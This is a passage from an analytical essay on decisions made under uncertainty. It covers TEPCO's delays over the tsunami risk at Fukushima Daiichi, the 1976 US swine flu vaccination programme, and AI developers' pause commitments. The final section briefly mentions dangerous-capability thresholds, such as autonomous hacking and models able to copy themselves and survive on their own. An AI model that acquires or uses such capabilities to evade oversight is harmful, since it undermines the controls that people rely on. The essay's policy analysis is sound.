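which is about 20% for 30 years. Each earthquake would break only about a quarter of the strip. The evaluation therefore expected one off any particular stretch of coast about every 530 years, a chance of roughly 6% in 30 years.

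According to the June 2025 judgment in a lawsuit by TEPCO's shareholders, available from the Courts of Japan, disaster officials in the Cabinet Office wanted to hold back the evaluation before it was published. They objected that it rested on very little data and could not guarantee that earthquakes would strike where none had before. They thought it a poor basis for heavy spending, and they got a warning about its limits added to the preface. In March 2003 the Headquarters graded its confidence in the evaluation on a scale from A to D, giving an A for the size of the earthquakes but a C, meaning "somewhat low", for their location and probability.

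The Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published a method for assessing tsunamis at nuclear plants five months before the evaluation. The method based designs on the largest known tsunamis in each stretch of sea, so it included no great earthquake near the trench off Fukushima. TEPCO used it to calculate its figure of 5.7 metres and raised some pump motors to match. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not check the new figure or update the plant's licence.

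Scientists disagreed about whether tsunami earthquakes could strike off Fukushima. When the Society surveyed experts in 2004, the seismologists gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that these earthquakes could strike anywhere along the trench and 0.4 to the view that they would not strike off Fukushima. That year, a TEPCO contractor gave the two views equal weight and calculated that a wave would reach 10 metres at reactor 4 slightly less than once in 100,000 years.

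### The 15.7-metre estimate

In September 2006 the government revised its earthquake guidelines for nuclear plants. The new version explicitly covered tsunamis, and NISA told operators to check their existing plants against it. By the end of 2007 TEPCO's civil engineers had concluded that they would have to use the 2002 evaluation, partly because experts who supported it would review the results.

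The company's top managers got their first hint of a higher tsunami estimate on 16 February 2008, at a meeting that staff called the "imperial conference" because the president attended. According to one slide, the design wave would rise to 7.7 metres or more. Other slides listed spare pump motors and better door seals. The minutes record no discussion of tsunamis. A manager later told prosecutors that the meeting had approved the plan, but in its 2025 judgment the court rejected his account and found that the managers had decided nothing.

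That spring the contractor used a computer model of the 1896 earthquake, which had happened much further north, to simulate the same earthquake off Fukushima. In the simulation, the water reached 9.3 metres in front of reactors 1 to 4, just below the ground level of 10 metres. But it rose to 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where it would flood the ground to a depth of 5.7 metres.

The engineers presented this to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, on 10 June. The figure astonished him and managers from other departments. Because water piles up against a vertical wall, a seawall would have to rise about 10 metres above the ground to keep the water out. With an offshore breakwater, a wall of about 3 metres might be enough. When Muto questioned the science, the head of the tsunami group admitted that the evaluation gave no clear grounds for its conclusion, but said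 that nobody could rule it out and that TEPCO would not pass the review without accounting for it. Muto asked for more detail on the probabilities, the permits for a breakwater and possible changes to equipment.

The group returned on 31 July. A breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. TEPCO was short of money. An earthquake in July 2007 had shut all seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its largest nuclear plant, and the company had to burn expensive fuel to replace their output. It lost about 150 billion yen in the year to March 2008, its first annual loss in 28 years, and about 85 billion yen the following year. Its two plants in Fukushima supplied about 23% of the electricity its region needed.

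Muto decided to keep the existing design wave and ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the evaluation. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, testified that he "lost heart". His superior, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time". Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager who had thought defences against a 15.7-metre wave unrealistic, later told prosecutors that he had no particular scientific grounds for resisting the figure.

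### Further study as a form of delay

In late 2008, while the Society was still working, the seismologist Kenji Satake gave TEPCO more evidence in a draft paper that reconstructed the tsunami from the Jogan earthquake of 869. That tsunami had crossed the plains around Sendai, north of the plant, where geologists had found the sand it left behind. Using Satake's model, the company calculated waves of about 9 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, which was lower than the ground around the reactors but far above the first cliff edge.

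Satake's paper concluded that further surveys were needed to identify the source, so TEPCO asked the Society to study this earthquake too. TEPCO also dug for tsunami deposits between November 2009 and March 2010. In January 2011 it reported finding none in the south of Fukushima prefecture. Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out that it did find some north of the plant, up to 4 metres above sea level. A Japanese seismologist told the Wall Street Journal that traces were unlikely at the plant itself because a high cliff had stood there.

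In June 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked a panel of the regulator, NISA, why TEPCO's interim safety report had left out the Jogan tsunami. NISA accepted the report the next month and asked TEPCO to respond appropriately as research on the tsunami progressed, but set no deadline for new defences.

The referral to the Society also delayed work unrelated to a seawall. The tsunami engineers knew about walls and breakwaters but not about reactors, so in July 2009 they proposed a team from several departments to consider the plant as a whole. Sakai asked the manager responsible for protecting equipment against earthquakes, who replied that they could hardly ask busy manufacturers to design for a wave of undetermined height. Sakai had to agree, because Muto had left it to the Society to determine the height. TEPCO turned the proposal down and did not set up a working group of this kind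 until August 2010. According to Okuyama, the engineers seem to have had only two chances to discuss the danger with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could meet senior people in the smoking room.

In early 2011 the Headquarters was preparing a new edition of its evaluation that would mention huge tsunamis on the Fukushima coast. On 3 March TEPCO and other power companies met the officials responsible, and TEPCO asked them to change wording that implied earthquakes causing such tsunamis had happened repeatedly. A draft of 8 March added that there was too little data to tell whether they had. TEPCO did not give NISA its 2008 calculations, including the 15.7-metre estimate, until 7 March, four days before the tsunami.

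TEPCO had run the risk for 31 months without getting an answer or doing anything substantial to make the plant safer.

### The case for the managers

Muto and his colleagues had better reasons for doubt than the outcome suggests. The Cabinet Office had doubted the 2002 evaluation, and the Headquarters had little confidence in its own claim about location. The Society's method, which was the professional standard, did not require TEPCO to assume a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. Another operator, Tohoku Electric, was also planning to tell experts that it did not need to design for one. A TEPCO spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International in 2011 that the 2008 figure came from a trial calculation under severe assumptions, "without reasonable wave source models".

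The evaluation described a magnitude 8 earthquake confined to one part of the trench, but the 2011 earthquake released roughly 30 times as much energy and ruptured several zones at once. Few seismologists had expected that. TEPCO also had a more obvious problem to deal with in 2008, because an earthquake had just shaken its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant harder than the designers had allowed for.

This defence has two weaknesses. First, the Society was not fully independent, since a TEPCO scientist was the senior author of the journal article that summarised its method. Second, the evaluation was less unusual than its critics suggested. Synolakis and Kânoğlu write that the best practice for nuclear plants was to assume that the largest earthquake on record could happen anywhere along the coast. They think TEPCO should have designed for at least magnitude 8.2, but TEPCO was still using about 7.5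 in a study it presented in November 2010.

The uncertainty still seems a fair reason not to order a seawall on 31 July 2008, but it is a much weaker reason for leaving the rest of the plant as it was.

### Protection that did not depend on the height of the wave

Engineers must know how high the water will come before they build a wall, but not before they fit watertight doors, seal the holes where pipes enter a building, put a generator and batteries on higher ground, or store spare pump motors. Any of these measures would help against a wide range of floods. Okuyama reports that such measures at other plants cost between tens of millions and billions of yen, not tens of billions. Many of the measures had already appeared on the February 2008 slides.

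The table compares waterproofing, at an assumed cost of 1 billion yen, with a seawall and breakwater, at an assumed cost of 50 billion. The calculations use the 13.3 trillion yen in damage that a Tokyo court attributed to the accident, and assume that either precaution would certainly work. The last two columns show how long each precaution would take to avoid an expected loss equal to its cost.

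| Yearly chance of a flood above 10 metres | Expected loss per year | Waterproofing | Seawall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 (TEPCO's contractor, 2004) | 0.13 billion yen | 7.5 years | 375 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 billion yen | 9 months | 38 years |
| 1 in 530 (every tsunami earthquake off Fukushima floods the site) | 25 billion yen | 2 weeks | 2 years |

The middle row is close to an estimate that TEPCO's engineers may have had by the end of 2010. The last row is based on the 2002 evaluation taken at face value, with the worst case assumed each time. The highest probability is almost 200 times the lowest, and the seawall is a good investment only at the highest. The waterproofing pays for itself within eight years at any of the probabilities, so even managers who rejected the evaluation should have wanted it.

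These figures are rough. The 2025 judgment notes that methods for calculating tsunami probabilities were still under development and that their results should not be compared directly with reactor safety targets. Waterproofing might also have failed, and if it had only a 50% chance of working, the times in its column would double. But the damage figure leaves out losses that money cannot replace.

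TEPCO's published figures made the plant look much safer than this. The company had estimated that the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in, would fail between 1.0 and 1.5 times in 100 million years at each of reactors 1 to 4. But it had counted only breakdowns inside the plant, not earthquakes or tsunamis. Even in the contractor's 2004 estimate, a flood above 10 metres was several hundred times more likely than a containment failure was in TEPCO's figures.

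Doors alone might not have been enough. The wave destroyed the seawater pumps, so even with electricity the operators could not have removed heat in the normal way. But reactors 2, 4 and 6 each had an air-cooled generator that did not need seawater, and spare motors could have restored some pumps. The plant had no spare batteries for controlling the reactors and only three fire engines. Workers took batteries from their own cars, and larger fire engines did not arrive until the fourth day. Reactor 2 kept some cooling for about 70 hours after the tsunami and reactor 3 for about 35, so equipment stored on a nearby hill could have reached them in time.

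The cheap measures were also the only ones TEPCO could have finished before the tsunami in March 2011. The waterproofing that the Tokyo District Court considered would have taken about two years, so if work had started on 31 July 2008, it would have been finished about seven months before the tsunami. A breakwater ordered on the same day would have been ready around the middle of 2012, more than a year after the tsunami. To finish a breakwater in time, TEPCO would have had to start by early 2007, before it had the 15.7-metre estimate but well after the 2002 evaluation.

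### Onagawa and Tokai Daini

Two other plants on the same coast survived the tsunami. One was Tohoku Electric's Onagawa, the plant closest to the earthquake. The water there rose to about 13 metres, about as high as at Fukushima Daiichi. In 1968 the company's planning committee had interviewed local people and concluded that the highest likely tsunami was only about 3 metres. But the committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, although it did not know how high they had been at Onagawa, and the company decided to build the plant at 14.8 metres.

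The earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by a metre, leaving a margin of only about 80 centimetres. Some water entered a basement through a conduit, and the plant lost two of its eight emergency generators. One of its five external power lines survived, partly by luck. TEPCO could not have copied Onagawa in 2008, because moving a plant to higher ground is practically impossible once it is built. But Onagawa shows that an operator could take the Jogan tsunami seriously forty years before anyone had modelled it properly.

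Tokai Daini, about 100 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, is a better comparison for the 2008 decision. Its owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, was partly owned by TEPCO and had TEPCO engineers on loan. The company used the 2002 evaluation in its planning without waiting for the Society. From December 2008 to September 2009 it fitted watertight doors and other barriers to the plant's buildings, for 33 million yen.

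It was also building a higher wall around the seawater pumps, after the local prefecture published a new tsunami scenario. Workers completed the wall on 9 March 2011, two days before the tsunami. The wall stood 6.1 metres above sea level, and the water reached 5.4 metres. Workers had not yet sealed the pipe openings in one of the two pump pits, and that pit flooded, which disabled one of the plant's three generators. The other two kept the reactor cool.

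The tsunami protection at Tokai Daini was a *staged precaution* that worked when it was only partly finished. It is weaker evidence that doors would have saved Fukushima Daiichi, because the water never reached Tokai Daini's main buildings and so did not test the doors there. Doors at Fukushima Daiichi would also have had to hold back about 5 metres of water.

### Would a wall have held?

Courts and engineers still disagree about whether a wall based on the 2008 estimate would have prevented the accident. In June 2022, the majority of Japan's Supreme Court reasoned that TEPCO would have built a wall to fit the calculated wave. In the calculation, the wave flooded the site from the south but stayed below ground level directly in front of the reactors. The 2011 tsunami was much larger and also came over the front, from the east. The majority concluded that much the same accident would probably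 have happened even with the wall.

Whether a seawall would have protected the plant depends mainly on where it would have stood. A wall only at the ends of the site would have left the front open to a wave 3 metres higher than the ground. A wall along the whole seaward side, rising to 20 metres above the sea as the engineers' sketch of June 2008 implied, would have been higher than the water almost everywhere, but it would also have had to withstand the force of the wave. The same tsunami largely destroyed the breakwater at Kamaishi, further north, which was the deepest in the world and had cost nearly $1.5 billion.

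Justice Mamoru Miura, who dissented, thought that the authorities should have required watertight buildings as well as a wall, and that this would probably have prevented the disaster. His view seems stronger to me, because an engineer who doubts a wave estimate has good reason not to rely on a single barrier. But the majority treated a wall as the normal remedy before 2011, and its view has prevailed in the courts. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held in *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024) that action by the regulator would not have prevented the accident, whether or not a wave higher than the site was foreseeable.

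### What investigators and courts concluded

The Carnegie Endowment found that TEPCO and NISA had neglected the history of tsunamis, modelled the danger poorly and failed to follow up the 2008 results. It noted that European operators had strengthened their plants after a flood at Blayais in France in 1999, and that the Japanese industry knew this. But it said only that better practice "might" have led TEPCO to predict the disaster. Synolakis and Kânoğlu are harsher, writing that experienced tsunami engineers would hardly have made such mistakes.

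TEPCO has given different accounts of what it knew about the tsunami risk. In June 2012 it reported that its staff could not have imagined such a tsunami. In October, under new management, it admitted having known that its defences were insufficient. According to AFP's *Japan's TEPCO admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012), the company described a "latent fear" that it would have to shut the plant until new safety measures were in place. It had also worried that visible improvements would alarm local people about the existing plant. This suggests that even a cheap measure carried a risk for TEPCO, since installing it might have led people to ask why the reactors had been running without it. When it was sued, the company again maintained that its precautions had been appropriate.

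The courts considered three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Main rulings |
| --- | --- |
| Evacuees against the state | The Supreme Court rejected liability by 3 to 1 in June 2022 |
| Shareholders against executives | The Tokyo District Court awarded 13.3 trillion yen in July 2022; the Tokyo High Court reversed this in June 2025 |
| Criminal negligence | The Tokyo District Court acquitted three executives in 2019; the Supreme Court made the acquittals of two final in March 2025 |

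High courts had found the state liable in three of the four cases that the Supreme Court ruled on, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF). The Supreme Court majority did not need to decide whether the wave was foreseeable, because it thought that regulation would not have stopped the accident.

In the shareholders' case, the District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). The sum covered compensation to victims (7.1 trillion yen), decontamination (4.6 trillion) and decommissioning (1.6 trillion). The court found that a fifth executive had also neglected his duty, but only from about July 2010. By then it was too late to finish the work before the tsunami, so he owed nothing.

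The High Court agreed that nuclear operators must use the latest knowledge to prevent severe accidents. But it asked whether the evidence of a tsunami had been strong enough to create a legal duty to act, and it weighed the scale of a possible disaster against TEPCO's obligation to supply electricity. It ruled that the executives "cannot be found to have had this foreseeability" before the earthquake, in the translation printed by the Taipei Times (2025). The court still held that they bore a heavy social responsibility, according to *東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), a protest against the ruling by the political party Greens Japan.

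The criminal case concerned deaths and injuries, including the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. Prosecutors had declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel twice voted to force a trial, according to *News Watch*, published by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group. In 2019 the court doubted that the evaluation was reliable enough, and it treated the alternative as shutting the plant down until TEPCO had completed its defences. A shutdown was a far more expensive precaution than a set of doors, so requiring it took stronger evidence. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, a former vice-president. The third defendant, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in October 2024. The law professor Masahide Maeda wrote in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025) that existing case law on negligence had made this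 result predictable.

Later rulings have been similar. On 22 January 2026 the Supreme Court made eight high court judgments in compensation cases final, including the Tokyo ruling of January 2024, according to the education ministry's *今回御報告する訴訟の一覧* (MEXT, 2026). *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (Zhang, Xinhua, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court again cleared the state but ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of 221 evacuees. TEPCO owes such compensation because Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable for accidents regardless of negligence.

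The investigators and the courts disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Carnegie, like Synolakis and Kânoğlu, asked whether good engineering would have prevented the accident, while the judges asked whether the law had required particular people to act on the evidence they had. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, objected in IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* that earthquakes and tsunamis are still unpredictable, so nobody could ever be liable for neglecting them under the High Court's reasoning. That probably goes too far, since stronger evidence could create a duty. But a rule that requires action only once the evidence is firm gives a company little reason to hurry its studies, because it need not take extra precautions while they continue.

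## The American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976

Unlike TEPCO, which waited for further study, the American government acted quickly in 1976. Within 41 days of identifying a new flu virus, it announced that it would vaccinate the whole population. The virus had made thirteen soldiers ill, one of whom had died. The epidemic never came, but more than 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare paralysis.

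The fullest account is *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). The next administration's health secretary asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to draw lessons from the programme, and they interviewed many of the people who had run it.

### Fort Dix and the memory of 1918

In January 1976, about 19,000 people lived at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, and nearly a third of them were new recruits (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*). Many caught flu that month. One soldier refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency responsible for infectious diseases, reported that he and three others had a virus normally found in pigs.

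Blood tests then suggested that the virus had infected 200 to 500 recruits, so it could pass from person to person. Most cases were mild, as the official who then headed the government's infectious disease institute recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*. Investigators found no cases in the surrounding towns, at other camps or abroad.

The virus worried experts because it resembled the one they blamed for the 1918 pandemic. That pandemic killed about 546,000 Americans, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, and many were healthy young adults. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to swine flu. Leading experts also believed that a pandemic followed whenever the flu virus's surface proteins changed this much, and that one was due by about 1979. They had very little evidence that pandemics came at regular intervals. A historical review that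 Neustadt and Fineberg cite found gaps of 10 to 49 years between definite pandemics.

### How a small chance became a certainty

The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought a pandemic was very likely. Nobody gave a number at the meeting, because the advisers regarded their estimates as personal judgement and not science. No one at the meeting thought the virus was as dangerous as the one in 1918, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, by Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC's virus laboratory.

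The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo recommending vaccination for everyone. It described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and mentioned the deaths of 1918. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the 1918 virus was returning and was projected to kill a million Americans. An adviser who thought a pandemic had a 2% chance of happening, and a 2% chance of being as deadly as 1918 if it did, would have put the chance of a pandemic that deadly at 1 in 2,500.

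President Gerald Ford met a group of experts on 24 March, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, and everyone supported the programme. Nobody raised objections when he asked for them, and nobody accepted his offer to discuss doubts privately. That afternoon Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child", and Congress provided the money within about three weeks. One of the experts later regretted not having said at the meeting that vaccination should wait until the threat was clearly real.

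### Making the vaccine and injecting it

Neustadt and Fineberg's central criticism is that the government decided in March both to make the vaccine and to inject it. It had to decide quickly whether to make it, because manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. If farmers slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, production could not restart for several months. The government could have decided later whether to inject the vaccine, since the first doses would not be ready until summer.

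In his memo, Sencer applied the egg deadline to the whole programme, calling it "go or no go", although making the vaccine and injecting people with it were separate steps. Buying the vaccine accounted for about $100 million of his $134 million estimate, while all of the medical risk came from injecting it.

One adviser, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, tried to separate the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to give it. He thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. According to a reporter who attended the 10 March meeting, Alexander asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. He wrote to Sencer in April that there was still time to hold back if no further outbreaks had appeared by September.

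Officials had reasons to avoid a second decision. One of Sencer's colleagues warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat "in the refrigerator". A White House budget official asked why the president should have to decide twice. Officials could expect criticism for vaccinating people unnecessarily, but much worse for holding back vaccine during a deadly epidemic.

The programme had no stopping rule, so officials could not respond to good news. In July, Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. This was accurate, but as Neustadt and Fineberg point out, officials who called the probability unknown had no estimate to lower. Most specialists privately thought the odds were dropping every week.

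A number would have let them say by how much. Suppose an adviser began with a 10% chance of a pandemic, and thought that a pandemic virus would have an 80% chance of causing another outbreak somewhere by September. If none appeared, the chance would fall to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9),

or about 2%.

Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking experts, before a programme starts, what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead. They suggest that Sencer could have prepared everything but held off on the injections until a set trigger was met, such as a second outbreak of a given size. That trigger would not have been met in 1976, because investigators found only a few scattered cases that autumn, most of them in people who had been around pigs.

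### Whether a stockpile would have been fast enough

The main objection to storing the vaccine was that flu might spread faster than anyone could distribute the doses. At a meeting in June, CDC officials argued that a vaccination campaign would take two to three months and people would need another two weeks to develop immunity. They expected a pandemic strain to be widespread in less than two months.

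Sabin, who had supported the programme in March, now wanted to stockpile the vaccine and have trained volunteers ready to vaccinate a whole area within a day or two. Trials had also weakened the case for immediate vaccination by showing that a single dose either failed to protect children or caused too many reactions. Children had been the main spreaders in earlier pandemics, and there would not be enough vaccine to give them all two doses. But most of the advisers still backed the CDC.

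Neustadt and Fineberg think the CDC's staff study was too pessimistic because it assumed that clinics would have to recruit new workers during the emergency and would close on Sundays. One sceptical state health commissioner claimed that, in six weeks, his state could have vaccinated everyone it could reach. Even so, immunity would have taken another two weeks to develop, and after eight weeks the virus might already have been everywhere.

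The programme's record gives some support to the CDC. In its busiest week it vaccinated 6.4 million people. At that rate, reaching 150 million would have taken 23 weeks. More people would presumably have sought vaccination during an epidemic, and vaccination rates in New York City, New Jersey and Connecticut rose after news of a single case in Missouri. A stockpile would probably have protected many people, but not in time for some in the first places the virus reached. Alexander accepted this risk, pointing out that the worst wave in 1918 had followed a milder one, so vaccine given after the first wave could still prevent many deaths.

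### The dispute over liability

In June the insurance industry refused to cover the four companies making the vaccine. Two years earlier, a court had upheld a $200,000 award against the vaccine maker Wyeth because it had not adequately warned the family of a baby who caught polio after vaccination. The insurers worried less about such awards than about the cost of defending an enormous number of baseless claims. The manufacturers kept producing vaccine but would not bottle it.

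Congress was reluctant to help until early August, when a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Laboratory tests soon ruled out flu, and Congress lost enthusiasm, but Ford pressed for action. On 12 August he signed a law under which people injured by the vaccine would claim against the federal government. The law took effect on 1 October, so nobody could receive the vaccine before then.

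The dispute had accidentally given the government the waiting period that Alexander wanted. Officials had a large supply of vaccine by then, and they began vaccinating even though they had seen more than seven months pass, including the southern hemisphere's winter, without another outbreak like the one at Fort Dix.

### Guillain-Barré syndrome and the suspension

On 11 October three elderly people died soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended vaccination, although tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine. Donald Millar, who managed the programme at the CDC, explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg think the CDC should have told the states and the press this beforehand.

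A real safety problem emerged in November, when a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and is occasionally fatal. About 5,000 Americans developed it every year, so one case was little evidence against the vaccine, and the CDC at first showed no interest. Then more reports arrived from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. By 14 December the CDC knew of 54 recent cases in ten states, 30 of them in people vaccinated in the month before they fell ill.

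On 13 December the experts Sencer consulted advised him to continue vaccinating. Three days later they recommended a suspension, and Ford agreed the same day. Officials could not put the risk on a consent form until they knew how large it was, and they had no epidemic to justify continuing in the meantime. The suspension was meant to last one month, but mass vaccination never resumed.

In January 1977 the CDC's advisers estimated that the vaccine caused one extra case of Guillain-Barré for every 100,000 to 200,000 people vaccinated. About one vaccinated person in two million died of it. For 40 million people, that means 200 to 400 extra cases and about 20 deaths. The head of the CDC's monitoring system had expected some nerve complications, but nobody had worked out how many would be acceptable if there was no pandemic.

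### A bad decision or bad luck

No epidemic appeared, which was the likely outcome even by the estimate of an adviser who put the chance of a pandemic at 20%. To judge the decision, one has to compare the lives the vaccine could have saved with the harm it did.

The table gives a rough estimate. It assumes that vaccinating 40 million of the country's 216 million people, with a vaccine that is 70% effective, would prevent 13% of the deaths in a pandemic. A pandemic like that of 1957 would kill 60,000 Americans, and one like 1918 would kill a million, as in Mathews's note. (The second figure is probably too high, since doctors in 1976 had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed flu.)

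| Chance of a pandemic | Expected deaths prevented if it is like 1957 | Expected deaths prevented if it is like 1918 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1,600 | 26,000 |
| 2% | 160 | 2,600 |
| 0.2% | 16 | 260 |

Compared with doing nothing, the programme looks good at any probability of a pandemic that the advisers considered in March. Even with a 2% chance of a mild pandemic, it would on average have prevented about eight times as many deaths as it caused, at a cost of roughly $840,000 per death prevented.

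But the government could also have made the vaccine and waited. Compared with that option, vaccinating in advance would save only the people a stockpile would have reached too late. If a stockpile saved half as many lives in a 1957-like pandemic as vaccinating in advance, vaccinating in advance would prevent more additional deaths than it caused if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.5%. If a stockpile saved 90% as many, the chance would have to be above 2.6%. These thresholds are based only on deaths, so they leave out hundreds of cases of paralysis and the other work that health departments put aside. One CDC official blamed the programme for a rise in measles.

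Making the vaccine was therefore a sound decision. Planning in March to inject it was a defensible gamble, although nobody then knew the risk of Guillain-Barré. A side effect ten times as deadly would have outweighed the expected benefit if the chance of a pandemic was 2% and the pandemic was mild. By October the chance of a pandemic had probably fallen far enough to make the case for vaccinating about as strong as the case against. The clearest mistake was starting the injections without estimating that chance again. Neustadt and Fineberg judge the programme more harshly, calling it a mistake to take all-out action without a manifest danger.

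### The officials' defence and the effect on trust

Two of the officials responsible, Sencer and Millar, defended the programme thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that when people might die, officials should do too much rather than too little. They compare the programme's cost, less than $500 million in 2006 dollars, with the potentially astronomical cost of a pandemic. Kilbourne also stood by immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

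The cost comparison is a strong argument for making the vaccine, but it does not show that people needed to be vaccinated before a second outbreak. Sencer and Millar themselves say that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate". They also concede that a programme becomes harder to change or stop once a president has adopted it.

There is little evidence that the affair damaged public trust in vaccination. In August, 53% of Americans told pollsters they intended to be vaccinated, and this share gradually fell after the Pittsburgh deaths. Yet the number of people vaccinated each week more than doubled over the following month, and Pittsburgh eventually vaccinated 43% of its adults, compared with 23% in Philadelphia. Neustadt and Fineberg admitted that nobody had good information, but they thought the overall effect on the public was small and might even have been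 positive, since millions of people had heard of flu vaccines for the first time.

The programme damaged the CDC's reputation among journalists and politicians. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that reporters widely trusted, and that it had now "lost its innocence". Sencer lost his job in February 1977. A year later, when the government proposed a much smaller flu programme for people at high risk, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu".

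## Pauses and pause commitments at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

The officials who ran the swine flu programme never decided beforehand what evidence would make them stop. Since 2023, some AI companies have tried to settle that kind of question in advance by publishing *if-then commitments*. In these, a company names a capability that would make an AI model dangerous and says what it will do if one of its models reaches it, such as adding certain safeguards or halting work until the safeguards are ready.

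The best-known commitments come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both *frontier developers*, companies that train some of the most capable AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking ability. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the lower threshold, "High". A model reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

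A commitment of this kind requires little of a company until the capability appears, so people who disagree about when that will happen can still agree on the response. The capability is the trigger, and it should appear before the harm does. DuPont's undefined pledge on CFCs had no such trigger. But the commitment works only if someone can tell whether a model has the capability, which has proved harder than the companies expected.

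### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with higher levels for more capable models, much as NIH had graded laboratories from P1 to P4. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

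Anthropic's policy had some success. The company activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, including software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and found the cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better safeguards, but does not report that it ever had to halt because of the policy.

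Anthropic also kept revising its triggers. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped using tests fixed in advance and instead required an argument that a model was still far from each threshold. It also decided that an early threshold, for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own, would no longer require level 3 safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before that level was needed. Anthropic gave sensible reasons for these changes, mainly that it had learned more about testing. But because it could change its own triggers, its promise was weaker than the original wording suggests.

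In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 and dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not, giving three reasons for the change (Anthropic, 2026).

First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company calls this the "zone of ambiguity", and it added the safeguards anyway. But it found that, being uncertain itself, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

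Anthropic's second reason was that it had hoped governments would step in as models crossed the thresholds, but American policy had instead moved towards competitiveness and growth.

The third reason was that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. A RAND report had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its upper levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

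All three rest on the argument that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Similarly, on a small scale, American CFC producers lost business to European ones after the aerosol ban.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published safety goals and with reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. It grades itself on the goals but does not treat them as binding. It also lists what the whole industry should do, but does not promise to do all of it alone. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve a risk report if the main justification for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

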